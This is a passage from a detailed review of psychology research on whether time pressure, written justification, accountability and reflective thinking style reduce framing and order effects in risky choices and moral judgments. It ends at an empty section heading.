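Huangfu and Zhu (2014), in *A Reexamination of the Robustness of the Framing Effect in Cognitive Processing*, gave the original problem to students in Beijing. In one experiment, 234 students answered on paper with no time limit, and 63% chose the risky programme when the outcomes were described as lives saved, compared with 67% when they were described as deaths, a gap of 4 points. In a second experiment, 177 students answered on a computer after being told to decide as soon as possible. The shares were 40% and 76%, a gap of 36 points.

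The difference between those gaps is too large to be due to chance, but speed may not be the cause. Huangfu and Zhu did not randomly assign students to the two experiments, which also differed in whether students answered on paper or on a screen, and in a class or one at a time. The unhurried group also showed almost no framing effect, which is unusual for this problem. Huangfu and Zhu suggest that students with time to think drew on other considerations, including a cultural tendency to accept risk, but did not test this.

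Other researchers have found that time pressure reduces framing effects. Guo and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Svenson and Benson in which a 40-second limit reduced the effect in both lotteries and the disease problem. Igou and Bless found in *On undesirable consequences of thinking* (2007) that the framing effect was smaller when people had 35 seconds to answer than when they had 95. It was also larger among people who expected to be accountable for their choice, which gave them more reason to think carefully.

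Their explanation is that people who think hard about a short scenario fill in what it leaves unsaid. If the wording has already made an outcome seem good or bad, they may add details that fit that impression. In one of their studies, effortful thinking did not enlarge the framing effect when the context made it less necessary to fill in gaps. Almeida and colleagues found a similar pattern in a single risky decision, where people's attitudes to risk differed between gains and losses only when they had ample time and were told to reflect.

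"Time pressure" means very different time limits in these experiments, so their results are less contradictory than they look. A one-second limit may stop people from taking in both options, while a 40-second limit lets most people read the problem and form a view, though it cuts some short. When Schwitzgebel and Cushman let academics answer at their own pace, the median time on the first rescue problem was 45 seconds. Framing effects may be largest in extremely hurried choices, shrink once people have read the options, and sometimes grow again as people elaborate on what they have read. This is a guess, because none of these experiments covers the whole range from one second to a minute and a half.

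The tasks also differ. People in the one-second experiments make hundreds of similar choices and can learn a routine for them, while people in the longer experiments usually judge one or two unfamiliar stories. A rater judging a new moral case is more like the people in the longer experiments, so the one-second results are a poor guide to how much time that rater needs.

### Slow answers compared with people's normal pace

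*Framing, Fast and Slow*, a conference poster by Lawson, Larrick and colleagues, reports an experiment that compared slow answers with hurried ones and with answers given at people's own pace. The experiment involved 1,846 people in two sessions at least 24 hours apart.

The poster concerns everyday and consumer judgments more than moral ones. In one problem, people judge how healthy a man who loves desserts is after reading either that he gets 80% of his calories from other foods or that he gets 20% from desserts. Participants answered two problems of each of six types, and the researchers measured how consistently each person answered the two versions of each problem.

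Not all six types are framing effects in the strict sense. One is the decoy effect, in which adding a third option changes people's preference between the first two. The added option changes the facts people are given, whereas the two dessert descriptions are equivalent. Only one of the six types involved gains and losses in risky choices, which is the type closest to the disease problem.

Some participants saw one version of each problem in the first session and the other version in the second. Among them, people made to answer slowly were more consistent than people made to answer fast (p = 0.013), but neither group differed reliably from people who answered at their own pace. Even the difference between fast and slow was small, at about 0.2 standard deviations given the p-value and roughly 300 people in each condition.

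The remaining participants saw both versions of a problem side by side. Hurrying made them less consistent than the control group (p < 0.001), perhaps because they had less time to notice that the two versions matched. As before, slowing people down gave no clear advantage over letting them set their own pace.

Showing people both versions together, a possibly simpler alternative to making them wait, made their answers more consistent overall. To find out why, Lawson and colleagues ran a separate study that varied which version came first on the page. When the version about gains came first, more people chose the sure option in both. They seem to have formed a view from the first wording they read and then matched their second answer to it. If so, wording still influences answers when both versions appear together, because an order effect partly replaces the framing effect, and a check for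 consistency alone would miss it.

People who scored well on the CRT were also more consistent, as were people who scored well on a numeracy test. Both advantages appeared even when a day or more separated the two versions. The advantage of high CRT scorers was larger when the versions were side by side (p = 0.029), as we would expect if reflective people were better at noticing that the versions match. The advantage of numerate people was about the same either way. Experimenters cannot randomly assign CRT scores, so high scorers may be more consistent because of other abilities associated with those scores, including skill with numbers.

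## Does having to give reasons reduce framing effects?

Asking people for a brief reason does not reliably reduce framing effects. Early experiments suggested that it does, and many psychologists accepted this, but the largest test, with 365 students and seven problems, did not support it. More demanding tasks, such as writing a memo or describing the options to a friend, have sometimes worked better. Hardly any of these experiments involved explicitly moral verdicts.

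Asking people for reasons is still a more promising manipulation than a short delay, because in Isler and colleagues' comparison it raised scores on reasoning puzzles and delay did not. So if a justification prompt fails to reduce a framing effect, it is harder to argue that the prompt didn't make people think.

### The early experiments

The evidence that giving reasons reduces framing effects came from a few studies in the 1990s, which LeBoeuf and Shafir reviewed before running their own. Miller and Fagley (1991) gave people the disease problem and some choices between money gambles, and asked half of them to give reasons for their choices. They reported that wording had a significant effect only on people who did not have to give reasons.

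The results for individual problems are less convincing. Two problems showed a framing effect among people who gave no rationale. Among people who gave one, the only problem that showed an effect was a different one. Several others showed no effect in either condition. Since the effect disappeared from two problems and appeared in another, chance is a plausible explanation for all three changes.

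Takemura ran two experiments with different results. In the 1994 experiment, people who justified their choices showed no framing effect. In the 1993 experiment, 54% of those who gave a justification chose the risky option under the "gain" wording and 81% did so under the "loss" wording. Takemura did not count this as a framing effect, because most people preferred the risky option both times. LeBoeuf and Shafir rightly disagree, since the size of the shift matters, not whether it crosses 50%. Justification may have narrowed the gap, but a large difference of 27 points remained.

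Sieck and Yates (1997) asked for much more than a line of explanation. As Sieck summarizes the instruction in *A Simple Way to Make Good Decisions*, people had to write a memo to themselves, making the best case they could for the option they planned to choose and explaining why it was the smart thing to do. People who wrote were reliably less biased than those who did not, and also more confident in their choices.

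LeBoeuf and Shafir note that people in the justification condition had to spend 50 minutes thinking about the problem before choosing. Even then, the benefit did not appear in every problem. In the disease problem, the share choosing the sure programme still differed by 18 points between the two wordings. The long wait also makes the cause unclear, because people may have worked out a fuller picture of the problem, as Sieck believes, or they may have forgotten the original wording. Separating these explanations would require another group that spent the same 50 minutes on something else. The extra confidence is not entirely a benefit either, because people may be surer of an answer that the wording partly produced.

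In two other studies, Fagley and Miller (1987) and Levin and Chapman (1990) asked every participant for reasons and still found framing effects. Neither study had a comparison group, so the results show that giving reasons doesn't eliminate framing effects but can't show whether it reduces them. Stanovich and West nevertheless wrote in 1998 that researchers had already demonstrated the benefit of providing a rationale.

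### Seven problems, with and without reasons

In their first study, LeBoeuf and Shafir tested this belief on a wider range of problems. Each of the 365 participants, all Princeton undergraduates, saw only one wording of each problem they received. Half the students had to state which option they preferred and "briefly tell us the rationale behind your choice" for every problem, while the other half only ticked an option.

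Besides the disease problem, the students faced some or all of these:

- In the money problem, they chose between a sure $400 and an equal chance of $300 or $500. The researchers varied the starting sum so that the outcomes looked like gains or losses.
- In the ticket problem, they decided whether to buy a $20 theatre ticket after losing either a $20 bill or a ticket worth $20.
- In the election problem, they chose between two candidates, Frank and Carl, whose policies stayed the same while the one representing the status quo changed.
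- In the cancer problem, they chose between surgery and radiation after reading either survival rates or death rates.
- In the pay problem, they judged the fairness of a fall in real wages that looked like either a pay cut or a raise.
- In the tax problem, they decided whether a per-child allowance should be larger for poor families, larger for rich ones or the same for both. One version described it as a benefit for having more children, and the other as a surcharge for having fewer.

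The pay and tax problems are about fairness, so they are closer to moral judgment than the choices about tickets or money. LeBoeuf and Shafir acknowledge that the versions of the ticket and election problems differ in slightly more than wording.

All seven problems showed a clear framing effect (p < 0.001 for each). The last column of the table gives the estimated chance that the study would have detected a difference if giving reasons had halved that effect. This estimate uses the usual approximation for interactions. It assumes groups of equal size and that the effect among students who gave no reasons was the same size as the overall effect.

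| Problem | People | Result under each wording | Chance of detecting a halving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disease | 234 | Risky programme: 28% (saved), 68% (die) | About 35% |
| Money | 333 | Gamble: 28% (gains), 57% (losses) | About 30% |
| Ticket | 230 | Buy a ticket: 83% (lost money), 63% (lost ticket) | About 15% |
| Election | 363 | Vote for Carl: 57% (Carl is status quo), 39% (Frank is) | About 15% |
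| Cancer | 331 | Radiation: 27% (survival), 51% (death) | About 20% |
| Pay | 360 | Fairness out of 4: 2.35 (cut), 2.79 (raise) | About 25% |
| Tax | 173 | Support for a larger allowance for the poor, from −1 to 1: 0.45 (benefit), −0.90 (surcharge) | About 98% |

Giving reasons did not significantly reduce the framing effect in any of the problems. It significantly changed the effect only in the cancer problem, where the effect was larger among students who gave reasons (interaction between wording and justification, p < 0.02). In the election problem, there was weak evidence that giving reasons strengthened the effect among students low in need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much people enjoy effortful thinking, and weakened it among those high in it (p < 0.06).

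Neither result is strong evidence. LeBoeuf and Shafir count one significant interaction out of 28, but only 21 of those involve wording, and chance alone would produce about one significant result among 21.

In the election problem, 40% of the students who gave reasons voted for Carl, compared with 56% of those who did not. Having to give reasons changed how they voted, but it did not clearly change how much the description of the candidates influenced them.

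The study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from giving reasons. For six of the seven problems, it had less than a 40% chance of detecting a halving of the framing effect. If giving reasons had halved all six effects, there would still have been roughly a one-in-five chance of finding no significant reduction in any of them. For the disease problem, however, the study had about a 90% chance of detecting a reduction if giving reasons had eliminated the effect, so the strongest claims from the early studies look doubtful.

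The tax problem is much more informative because its wording had a very large effect. Students leaned towards a larger allowance for the poor when they read about a benefit, and overwhelmingly towards a smaller one when they read about a surcharge. With an effect that large, 173 people were enough to detect a reduction of about a third. There was no significant interaction between wording and giving reasons, so it is implausible that giving a brief rationale halved the framing effect on this question of fairness.

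LeBoeuf and Shafir could have tested justification more sensitively by combining answers across the problems. They calculated how often each student's answers followed the wording, but used this score only to study need for cognition.

### Why the task matters

Later experiments gave mixed results. *위험결정에서 인지처리수준이 틀 효과에 미치는 영향* (이 and 이, 2009), a Korean study of how depth of processing affects framing, required one group to choose on the basis of reasons. On a problem about human lives, the framing effect was significant in the control group but not in the reasons group. As with Miller and Fagley's result, this doesn't by itself show that the requirement greatly reduced the effect.

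In *Decision framing*, Simon, Fagley and Halleran (2004) found that asking for a reason had no effect on framing in an experiment with 206 people. In a second experiment, with 257 people, they asked some participants to write out the options as they would describe them to a friend. The framing effect disappeared among those who did this and were also high in need for cognition, but not among the others.

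The study divided 257 people by wording, task and need for cognition, which leaves about 32 in each of eight groups if the groups are equal. With groups this small, an experimenter would probably miss a remaining gap of 20 points. The interaction was significant, so the combination probably reduced the framing effect, but it may not have removed it.

Rewriting the options might reduce framing effects when giving a rationale doesn't, because rewriting requires people to rework the wording. They can take a rationale such as "it definitely saves 200 people" straight from the description.

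People who have to list reasons for and against a choice must at least consider the other option, but they can still write the whole list in the original wording, weighing the certainty of saving 200 people against the hope of saving all 600. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's reflection instructions included a similar request but did not require written arguments, so their null result is only a partial test of whether listing reasons reduces framing effects.

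Describing the options to a friend lets people reword them. Some might write that a third of the people would live and the rest would die, which states both outcomes, while others might copy the original almost word for word. People who enjoy thinking may be more likely to include both outcomes, which would explain why the task helped only them.

On this account, writing Sieck and Yates's memo should have strengthened the framing effect, since people had to argue for the option they already favoured. Yet it seems to have weakened the effect. Either 50 minutes is long enough for people to see the problem another way even while arguing for one side, or the time helped more than the arguing did.

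### Answering to someone else

Accountability, the expectation of having to defend a choice to someone, gives people a motive to think carefully but doesn't tell them what to think about. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on when it reduces biases, leaves them unchanged or makes them worse. They concluded that people are most likely to think self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to an audience whose views they don't know. People who know what their audience thinks can simply agree with it, and people who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they said. Summarising the findings in an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock said that only quite specialised forms of accountability make people more self-critical and more resistant to bias.

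According to Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, accountability can improve the accuracy of people's probability estimates and make them take contrary evidence more seriously. It can also deepen their commitment to failing projects, distract them with uninformative details and make them avoid risk indiscriminately. In the disease problem, a general dislike of risk would push people towards the sure programme under both wordings. This would change how often people chose it on average, but not necessarily the difference between the two wordings.

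Accountability makes some biases worse because people look for the choice that is easiest to defend. In *Choice Based on Reasons*, Simonson found that the decoy effect tended to be stronger among consumers who expected to justify their decisions to others. They can defend the chosen product by pointing out that it is clearly better than the added option, or decoy. In *Thinking About Decisions*, McElroy, Dickinson and Levin (2019) describe a similar problem with strawberry jam, where people who had to analyse their preferences and prepare for an evaluation made choices that agreed less with expert ratings.

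The audience may matter as much as the reasons. *Regret salience and accountability in the decoy effect* reports two experiments, with 62 and 242 people, in which drawing people's attention to possible regret eliminated the decoy effect. In the larger experiment, making people accountable to others did not reduce the effect and may have increased it. The proposed explanation is that a weak reason may satisfy an outside audience, while people who imagine regretting the choice examine it more critically.

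Vieider (2008), in *Separating Real Incentives and Accountability*, directly tested the effect of accountability on framing, though with choices about money. The study gave 166 people in Rotterdam two descriptions of the same choice. In one, they received €20 and could add a sure €5 or take a 25% chance of adding €20. In the other, they received €40 and could give up a sure €15 or take a 75% chance of losing €20. In both versions, the sure option leaves them with €25, and the gamble leaves them with €40 a quarter of the time and €20 otherwise.

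In Vieider's experiment, about half of the participants expected an interview about their choices, and the rest knew that nobody could trace their answers. Those expecting an interview took almost seven minutes longer to complete the whole questionnaire and gave conflicting answers to the two versions less often (38% against 54%, p = 0.04). Real payments, which Vieider varied separately, made no clear difference to how often participants gave conflicting answers.

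This is better evidence of consistency than of resistance to framing, because both versions were on the same page and Vieider wanted people to compare them. The framing gap is the share of people who switched in the usual direction minus the share who switched the other way. It was 24 points without accountability (39% minus 15%) and 11 points with it (25% minus 14%). If accountability had no effect on the gap, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in five.

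Accountability enlarged the framing effect in Igou and Bless's research, but the two results may be compatible. Vieider interprets the earlier research as showing that accountability helps when people know the right answer or can work it out, and otherwise pushes them towards the answer that is easiest to justify. People who see both versions can tell that they should answer them the same way, but those who see only one can't make that comparison, and its wording gives them an easy justification.

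### Judges who write their reasons

Few studies have directly tested whether giving reasons reduces framing effects in moral or legal judgments, and even fewer have tested whether written reasons reduce order effects. The most relevant experiments come from courts, where judges give reasons as part of their job. Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, tested serving Chinese judges, some of whom received information that made them feel negatively towards a defendant. This information influenced judges who had to write their reasons before deciding significantly less than it influenced those who decided straight away.

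Liu tested the right kind of interaction, but with dislike of a defendant, which is not a framing effect. Judges know that they should not let such feelings affect a decision, so a judge who notices the dislike while writing has a reason to discount it. Someone who reads about lives saved has no similar reason to discount the description, because it is accurate and relevant.

Something other than the writing itself may have reduced the bias, because in Liu's second study a forced period of deliberation reduced it to a similar degree. In a third study, delegating the writing of reasons, much as some judges leave the drafting of opinions to their clerks, reinforced the bias. If written reasons do help, the person making the judgment probably has to do the thinking personally, before deciding.

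Most research since 2020 has addressed other questions. Katz and Zamir (2025) note in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* that several earlier studies examined whether giving reasons makes judges less vulnerable to biases. They instead study whether it makes judges less inclined to depart from formal legal rules.

Other experiments with Chinese judges suggest that written reasons can conceal what influenced a decision. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, found that factors outside the law swayed judges, who could then use various legal techniques to rationalise the result. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2021), in *Precedents and Chinese Judges*, found that earlier cases appeared to significantly influence judges' decisions, though the judges rarely mentioned them. Chinese law bars judges from citing earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, so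 the omission may reflect this rule more than a lack of self-knowledge.

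## Are reflective people less affected by wording and order?

When people see only one version of a problem, its wording seems to sway the most reflective people about as much as everyone else. Reflective people answer more consistently when they see both versions, probably because they are more likely to notice that the two are equivalent. Most of this evidence comes from the disease problem and from choices about money. Researchers have hardly tested whether reflective people show smaller order effects in moral judgment.

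### How the two main measures work

The Cognitive Reflection Test measures performance by counting how many puzzles people answer correctly. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. Many think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Shane Frederick's original test, published in 2005, has three puzzles of this kind.

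The need-for-cognition scale measures how much people say they like thinking. In the usual version, they rate their agreement with 18 statements, such as "I find satisfaction in deliberating hard and for long hours", from −4 to +4. Agreeing with statements that express a dislike of thinking lowers the score. Totals run from −72 to +72.

Scores on need for cognition and the CRT-2 are only weakly related. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (Weatherhead, Salim and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.12 between them in about 470 adults. People who enjoy thinking are only slightly better at resisting a tempting wrong answer, so a finding about one measure may not hold for the other.

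The CRT also partly measures mathematical ability. Byrd (2021), in *Reflective Reasoning & Philosophy*, notes that some researchers could not distinguish scores on mathematical reflection tests from scores on ordinary maths tests. But Meyer, Attali and colleagues, in *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, found that an eight-item CRT had greater predictive validity than eight maths problems of similar difficulty that had no tempting wrong answer. They attributed this advantage to reflection.

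Another problem is that many participants already know the puzzles. In Weatherhead and colleagues' study, between 40% and 74% of participants had seen each CRT-2 puzzle before, and the test's reliability was only 0.24, where 1 is perfectly consistent. At that level, a true correlation of 0.20 between reflectiveness and something else would appear as about 0.10. When a study uses well-known puzzles and finds no relationship, the reason may be that the puzzles measure reflectiveness poorly.

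### Why a correlation would not show that reflection helps

Even if people with high CRT scores showed smaller framing effects, getting other people to reflect might not reduce theirs. High scorers also tend to be better with numbers and to do better on tests of general ability, and those abilities could explain the difference.

Numeracy alone could produce the correlation between CRT scores and susceptibility to framing. Suppose numeracy correlates at 0.5 with CRT scores and at −0.2 with susceptibility, and reflection has no effect. CRT scores would then correlate at −0.1 with susceptibility (0.5 × −0.2), and a study of 800 people would have about an 80% chance of finding that correlation statistically significant.

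Less numerate people seem to be more affected by wording in some framing experiments. Mandel and Kapler (2018), in *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making*, describe a 2006 experiment by Peters and colleagues in which people rated students' work after reading either that 74% of the exam answers were correct or that 26% were incorrect. The wording had a larger effect on less numerate people. A later experiment found the same for risky choices, but another found no such difference in judgments of how risky a medication was.

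Even if reflective people were just as susceptible to framing and order effects as others, prompting people to reflect might still reduce those effects, because people who are able to reflect don't always do so. Someone might look out for tricks in the bat-and-ball puzzle and then read a story about a disease without suspicion.

### People who see only one wording

The best-known evidence that reflective people resist framing comes from Smith and Levin (1996), in *Need for Cognition and Choice Framing Effects*. They divided people into high and low scorers on need for cognition and gave each person one wording of a problem, about money in the first experiment and medical treatment in the second. In both experiments, they found a framing effect only among the low scorers.

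This doesn't establish that the two groups differed. LeBoeuf and Shafir point out that the high scorers still leaned in the direction the wording favored, though not significantly, and that the study had fewer participants than their first study.

LeBoeuf and Shafir measured need for cognition in the 365 students who answered their seven problems with or without giving reasons. The framing effect did not differ significantly between high and low scorers on any of the seven problems. As with the tests of giving reasons, the tests on most individual problems could have missed a moderate difference. But this time they also ran a more sensitive test, which combined each student's answers into the proportion that followed the wording.

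That proportion averaged 0.63, compared with the 0.50 expected if wording had no influence. Its correlation with need for cognition was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.08 to 0.12. If the half of the students who most enjoyed thinking had been only half as susceptible as the rest, the correlation would have been about −0.2, which is outside that interval. They could still have been up to about a quarter less susceptible. This is the strongest evidence that enjoying thought does little to reduce people's susceptibility to a single wording.

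Mandel and Kapler tested several measures of thinking style together, including the CRT. They used a money version of the disease problem, in which an investment worth $600 has gone bad. The sure option was worded as either "keep exactly one-third ($200)" or "lose exactly two-thirds ($400)", and the gamble offered a one-third chance of keeping everything. They added "exactly" because many people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". Read that way, the two standard wordings describe different outcomes, so a person who answers them differently isn't necessarily inconsistent.

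In the first experiment, with 190 Canadian undergraduates, 75% took the sure option under the "keep" wording and 51% under the "lose" wording. In the second, with 316 online workers in Canada and the United States, the shares were 65% and 48%. Participants completed the CRT and questionnaires on need for cognition, how comfortable they were with numbers, and how open they were to evidence against their beliefs. The online workers also took a test that supposedly measures reliance on the right or left half of the brain. After controlling for which wording people had read, none of these measures significantly predicted whether they chose in line with it.

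Before that adjustment, CRT scores in the first experiment did correlate with following the wording. By chance, students who read the "keep" wording had higher CRT scores, and they also more often made choices that matched the wording. Mandel and Kapler say the correlation ran in the predicted direction, but their other figures imply that high scorers followed the wording slightly more often, not less. After the adjustment, the correlation was no longer significant (r = 0.11, p = 0.12).

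Across all 506 people, following the wording correlated at 0.02 with CRT scores and 0.08 with need for cognition. Both correlations are close to zero, and a protective effect would have made them negative. The CRT was reasonably reliable in these samples (0.71 and 0.80), so overuse of its puzzles doesn't explain the result.

Mandel and Kapler say that the results are clearly not due to a lack of statistical power, but that depends on how much we expect reflectiveness to reduce the framing effect. Each person made only one choice, and the overall framing gap was about 19 points. By the usual approximation for interactions, a study of this size would almost certainly have detected a difference if the more reflective half had shown no framing effect, but it had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting one if their effect was half as large as the less reflective half's.

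Other studies have given mixed results. Mandel and Kapler cite two that linked CRT scores to framing effects and two that did not. In two more, need for cognition made no difference to framing. They argue that a weak but real relationship would produce this mixture, since some studies would detect it and others would miss it. They estimate that the relationship is between very small and small.

They also reject any theory that attributes framing effects largely to fast, intuitive thinking. But they did not measure whether people with high scores thought any harder about the investment, so their data don't quite support this conclusion. The results do show that choosing reflective people is unlikely to produce answers that don't depend on wording.

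### People who see both wordings

In their second study, LeBoeuf and Shafir gave 292 Princeton undergraduates both wordings of the disease and election problems. The two wordings were about 50 minutes apart for the disease problem and 25 for the election problem, in which the candidates also had new names the second time. Students filled in the need-for-cognition scale at the end, and the researchers split them into two groups at the median score.

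The first answers showed clear framing effects. In the disease problem, 25% of students chose the risky programme when they first read about lives saved, compared with 57% when they first read about deaths. In the election, 63% voted for Carl when he represented the status quo, and 47% when his opponent did. Neither effect differed detectably between students high and low in need for cognition. If the effect had been half as large among high scorers, the disease problem alone would have had only about an even chance of detecting the difference, but the result agrees with the more sensitive test in the first study.

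The difference appeared when the students met the second version:

| Share choosing the same option both times | Low need for cognition | High need for cognition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disease problem | 65% | 79% |
| Election problem | 56% | 68% |
| Both problems | 33% | 52% |

LeBoeuf and Shafir infer that people follow a rule of consistency when they notice that it applies. The rule applies only to the second description of a problem, because at the first there is no earlier choice to be consistent with. Students high in need for cognition were apparently more likely to recognise the problem the second time and repeat their earlier choice.

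LeBoeuf and Shafir describe the consistency of people high in need for cognition as "an artifact of sorts", because their choices still reflect the wording they saw first. Someone who started with lives saved will tend to take the sure programme twice, and someone who started with deaths will tend to gamble twice.

In a 1998 study by Stanovich and West, people who avoided framing effects had higher cognitive ability. But each participant saw both wordings, and Stanovich and West did not report whether ability predicted resistance to framing in answers to the first wording. Their result may therefore show only that people with higher ability are better at noticing when a problem is repeated.

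If reflective people are more consistent because they notice that the two versions describe the same problem, a longer gap between the versions should weaken their advantage. In a later study led by Levin, which put a week between the two wordings, need for cognition was unrelated to consistency. But in Lawson and colleagues' experiment, people with high CRT scores were still more consistent after a day or more.

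The results of the second study may simply reflect that people high in need for cognition give steadier answers, whether or not the wording changes. LeBoeuf and Shafir had no comparison group that answered the same wording twice, and much of the switching had little to do with framing. In the election problem, 43% of the students who changed their answer moved against the direction of the wording.

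LeBoeuf and Shafir found no difference between high and low scorers in the share of switches that followed the wording, which slightly favours the consistency rule. If high scorers had merely made fewer random switches, that share should have been larger among them. But only about 80 students switched on the disease problem, too few for a sensitive comparison.

The same figures show how much a within-subjects test can understate the influence of wording. In the disease problem, 28% of students switched answers, three-quarters of them in the expected direction. The net shift was therefore about 14 points (21% minus 7%), less than half the 32-point gap in first answers.

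### Order effects and moral cases

Whether reflective people resist order effects matters to a dispute about philosophical method. Experiments have found that people judge philosophers' imaginary cases differently depending on irrelevant factors, including the order of the cases. Some philosophers reply that these experiments record hasty reactions, and that only careful judgments count as evidence for a theory. Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021) call this reply the reflection defense in *On Second Thought*.

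If reflection reduces the influence of factors such as wording and order, reflective people should be less sensitive to them. Kneer and colleagues report that two earlier studies, by Weinberg, Alexander, Gonnerman and Reuter (2012) and by Gerken and Beebe (2016), gave this prediction little support. People who scored high on need for cognition or the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) were no less sensitive to order, to the context of a case or to the font in which they read it.

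These studies are at best indirect evidence about moral judgment, because they focused on whether a character in a story knows something. People may hold their moral views more firmly than their views about what counts as knowledge, or feel more strongly about them, and either difference could change how much an earlier case affects their judgment. The results are still evidence against the general idea that a reflective temperament protects people from order effects.

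One positive result comes from a more clearly moral topic, the Knobe effect. This is people's tendency to say that harmful side effects are brought about intentionally and that beneficial ones are not. In a 2011 study by Pinillos and colleagues, people with higher CRT scores were less likely to show this pattern. But harming and helping are different acts, so this isn't a framing effect in the strict sense. Kneer and colleagues point out that the result supports the reflection defense only if the pattern is a bias, which philosophers dispute. Pinillos and colleagues also used the CRT as a measure of general intelligence, so they did not attribute the difference specifically to reflection.

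Comparing philosophers with other academics provides another indirect test because, as Byrd notes, people with more training in philosophy tend to score higher on reflection tests. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, philosophers' order effects on individual trolley cases were not detectably smaller than other academics'. But the experiment did not measure reflectiveness, so it can't show whether the most reflective participants were less affected by order.

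Researchers using the CRT have recently studied mostly which verdicts reflective people reach, not how easily those verdicts change. *Reflection-Philosophy Order Effects and Correlations Across Samples* (Byrd, 2025) relates reflection to decisions about ten thought experiments, some of them ethical. The "order" in the title refers to whether people took the reflection test before or after the thought experiments, not to the order of the cases.

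Weatherhead and colleagues used two everyday stories. In one, an unhelpful friend disrupts a restaurant booking for another friend's birthday, and in the other, an online influencer warns against a medicine that a doctor has prescribed. To measure reflection, the researchers wrote four puzzles that few participants had seen before. In the restaurant story, the odds that a participant appealed to fairness or loyalty were about a third higher for each additional puzzle answered correctly. Everyone read the same version of each story, so the study can't show whether reflective participants would have made the same judgments with different wording.

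## Does prompting reflection change the verdicts themselves?

Prompts to reflect sometimes change moral verdicts, but the changes are usually small and vary in direction. The best-known finding, that solving puzzles first makes people more willing to sacrifice one person to save several, has mostly failed to replicate. Asking people to think about their reasons, by contrast, seems to make them give more weight to moral rules.

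A change in verdicts would not show that reflection reduces framing effects, because a prompt can shift everyone's judgments without changing the gap between frames. Roughly this happened in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study, where academics gave fewer equal ratings after reflecting but showed no detectable change in order effects. Studies of verdicts are still useful because they show whether a prompt affects moral thinking at all.

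### Puzzles before dilemmas

In *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) tested a prediction of Joshua Greene's dual-process theory. According to this theory, an automatic emotional response makes people reject harming someone, but slower reasoning about costs and benefits can lead them to accept the harm when it saves more lives. Psychologists call accepting such a sacrifice a utilitarian judgment and refusing it a deontological one.

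In the first experiment, people took the three-puzzle CRT either before or after judging three dilemmas. In one, a submarine captain can shoot a dying crewman so the oxygen lasts for the others. In another, a mother can smother her crying baby to keep soldiers from finding a group in hiding. The third is a version of Push. People who did the puzzles first rated the sacrifices more acceptable, with an average rating of 3.77 on a 7-point scale, compared with 3.25 for those who judged the dilemmas first. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.05), and the comparison left out everyone who got no puzzle right.

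Pereira (2024), in *Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene (2012, Cognitive Science)*, repeated this experiment with less familiar puzzles and summarised earlier attempts by Attie and Knobe (2017) and Fereday (2019). A positive d in the table means that people who did the puzzles first were more accepting of the sacrifice.

| Study | People | Average rating, puzzles first | Average rating, dilemmas first | d |
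| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paxton and colleagues | 92 | 3.77 | 3.25 | 0.43 |
| Attie and Knobe | 298 | 3.19 | 2.99 | 0.13 |
| Fereday | 84 | 3.54 | 3.66 | −0.08 |
| Pereira | 160 | 2.74 | 2.96 | −0.18 |

None of the three replications found a significant difference. Their average effect, weighted by sample size, is almost exactly zero, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.16 to 0.18, well below the original estimate. Attie and Knobe's study alone had about a 96% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. Pereira aimed for 95% power but used the sample size needed for each group as the total, so the study's power was only about 78%.

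Paxton and two colleagues found the effect again in 2014 with a different dilemma, but that study had only 17 participants. A sample that small can detect only very large differences, and the difference in this study was 2.5 points on the 7-point scale.

A second piece of evidence from the original experiment was that people who solved more of the puzzles were more accepting of the sacrifices if they did the puzzles first (r = 0.39), but not if they did them afterwards (r = −0.03). This suggested that the act of reflecting mattered, and not just being a reflective person. In Pereira's data the two correlations were 0.24 and 0.11, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.42).

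### Time to consider an argument

Paxton and colleagues' second experiment came closer to testing whether reflection improves moral judgment. People read about consensual incest between adult siblings, then read a strong or weak argument that it was morally acceptable. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one only when people had extra time to deliberate.

This interaction is between reflection and the quality of an argument, which ought to affect people's judgments. A person could become more responsive to good reasons without becoming less responsive to irrelevant wording.

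Herec, Sýkora and colleagues (2022), in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, ran two preregistered replications, both with considerably larger samples than the original study. They gave Czech students a strong or a weak argument and either no time or two minutes to think about it. In the first replication, with 347 students, neither the strength of the argument nor the time made a difference. In the second, with 717, the strong argument was slightly more persuasive, but having two minutes did not increase its advantage. The effect may still exist in other populations, but there is now little reason to expect two minutes of thought to help people tell good moral arguments from bad ones.

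### The average across many experiments

Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, pooled 68 studies of sacrificial dilemmas, with 14,003 participants in total. Some studies encouraged careful thought through instructions, delays or puzzles. Others hindered it by hurrying people, tiring them or giving them something to memorise.

On average, more thought made people very slightly more utilitarian (g = 0.06, where g is a version of d adjusted for small samples), though the effect was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). When verdicts are split about evenly, an effect of this size is a difference of about 3 percentage points. A trim-and-fill correction for missing studies moved the estimate to −0.02.

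Perhaps the manipulations failed to make people think. Studies whose manipulation passed a check, mostly a comparison of response times, showed a small effect (g = 0.11, p = 0.04). But this effect was not reliably larger than the effect in other studies, and response times are a weak check.

The average could also be near zero because real effects cancel out. Reflection might make people more accepting of some sacrifices and less accepting of others. The results varied far more than chance would explain, and Rehren attributes about 81% of the variation to differences between results from the same study.

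*Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* reports one of the largest experiments in the collection. The 559 people who had to wait gave utilitarian answers 45.3% of the time, and the 543 under time pressure did so 48.6% of the time. The difference was not significant and was in the opposite direction to Greene's prediction.

### Feedback on two kinds of test

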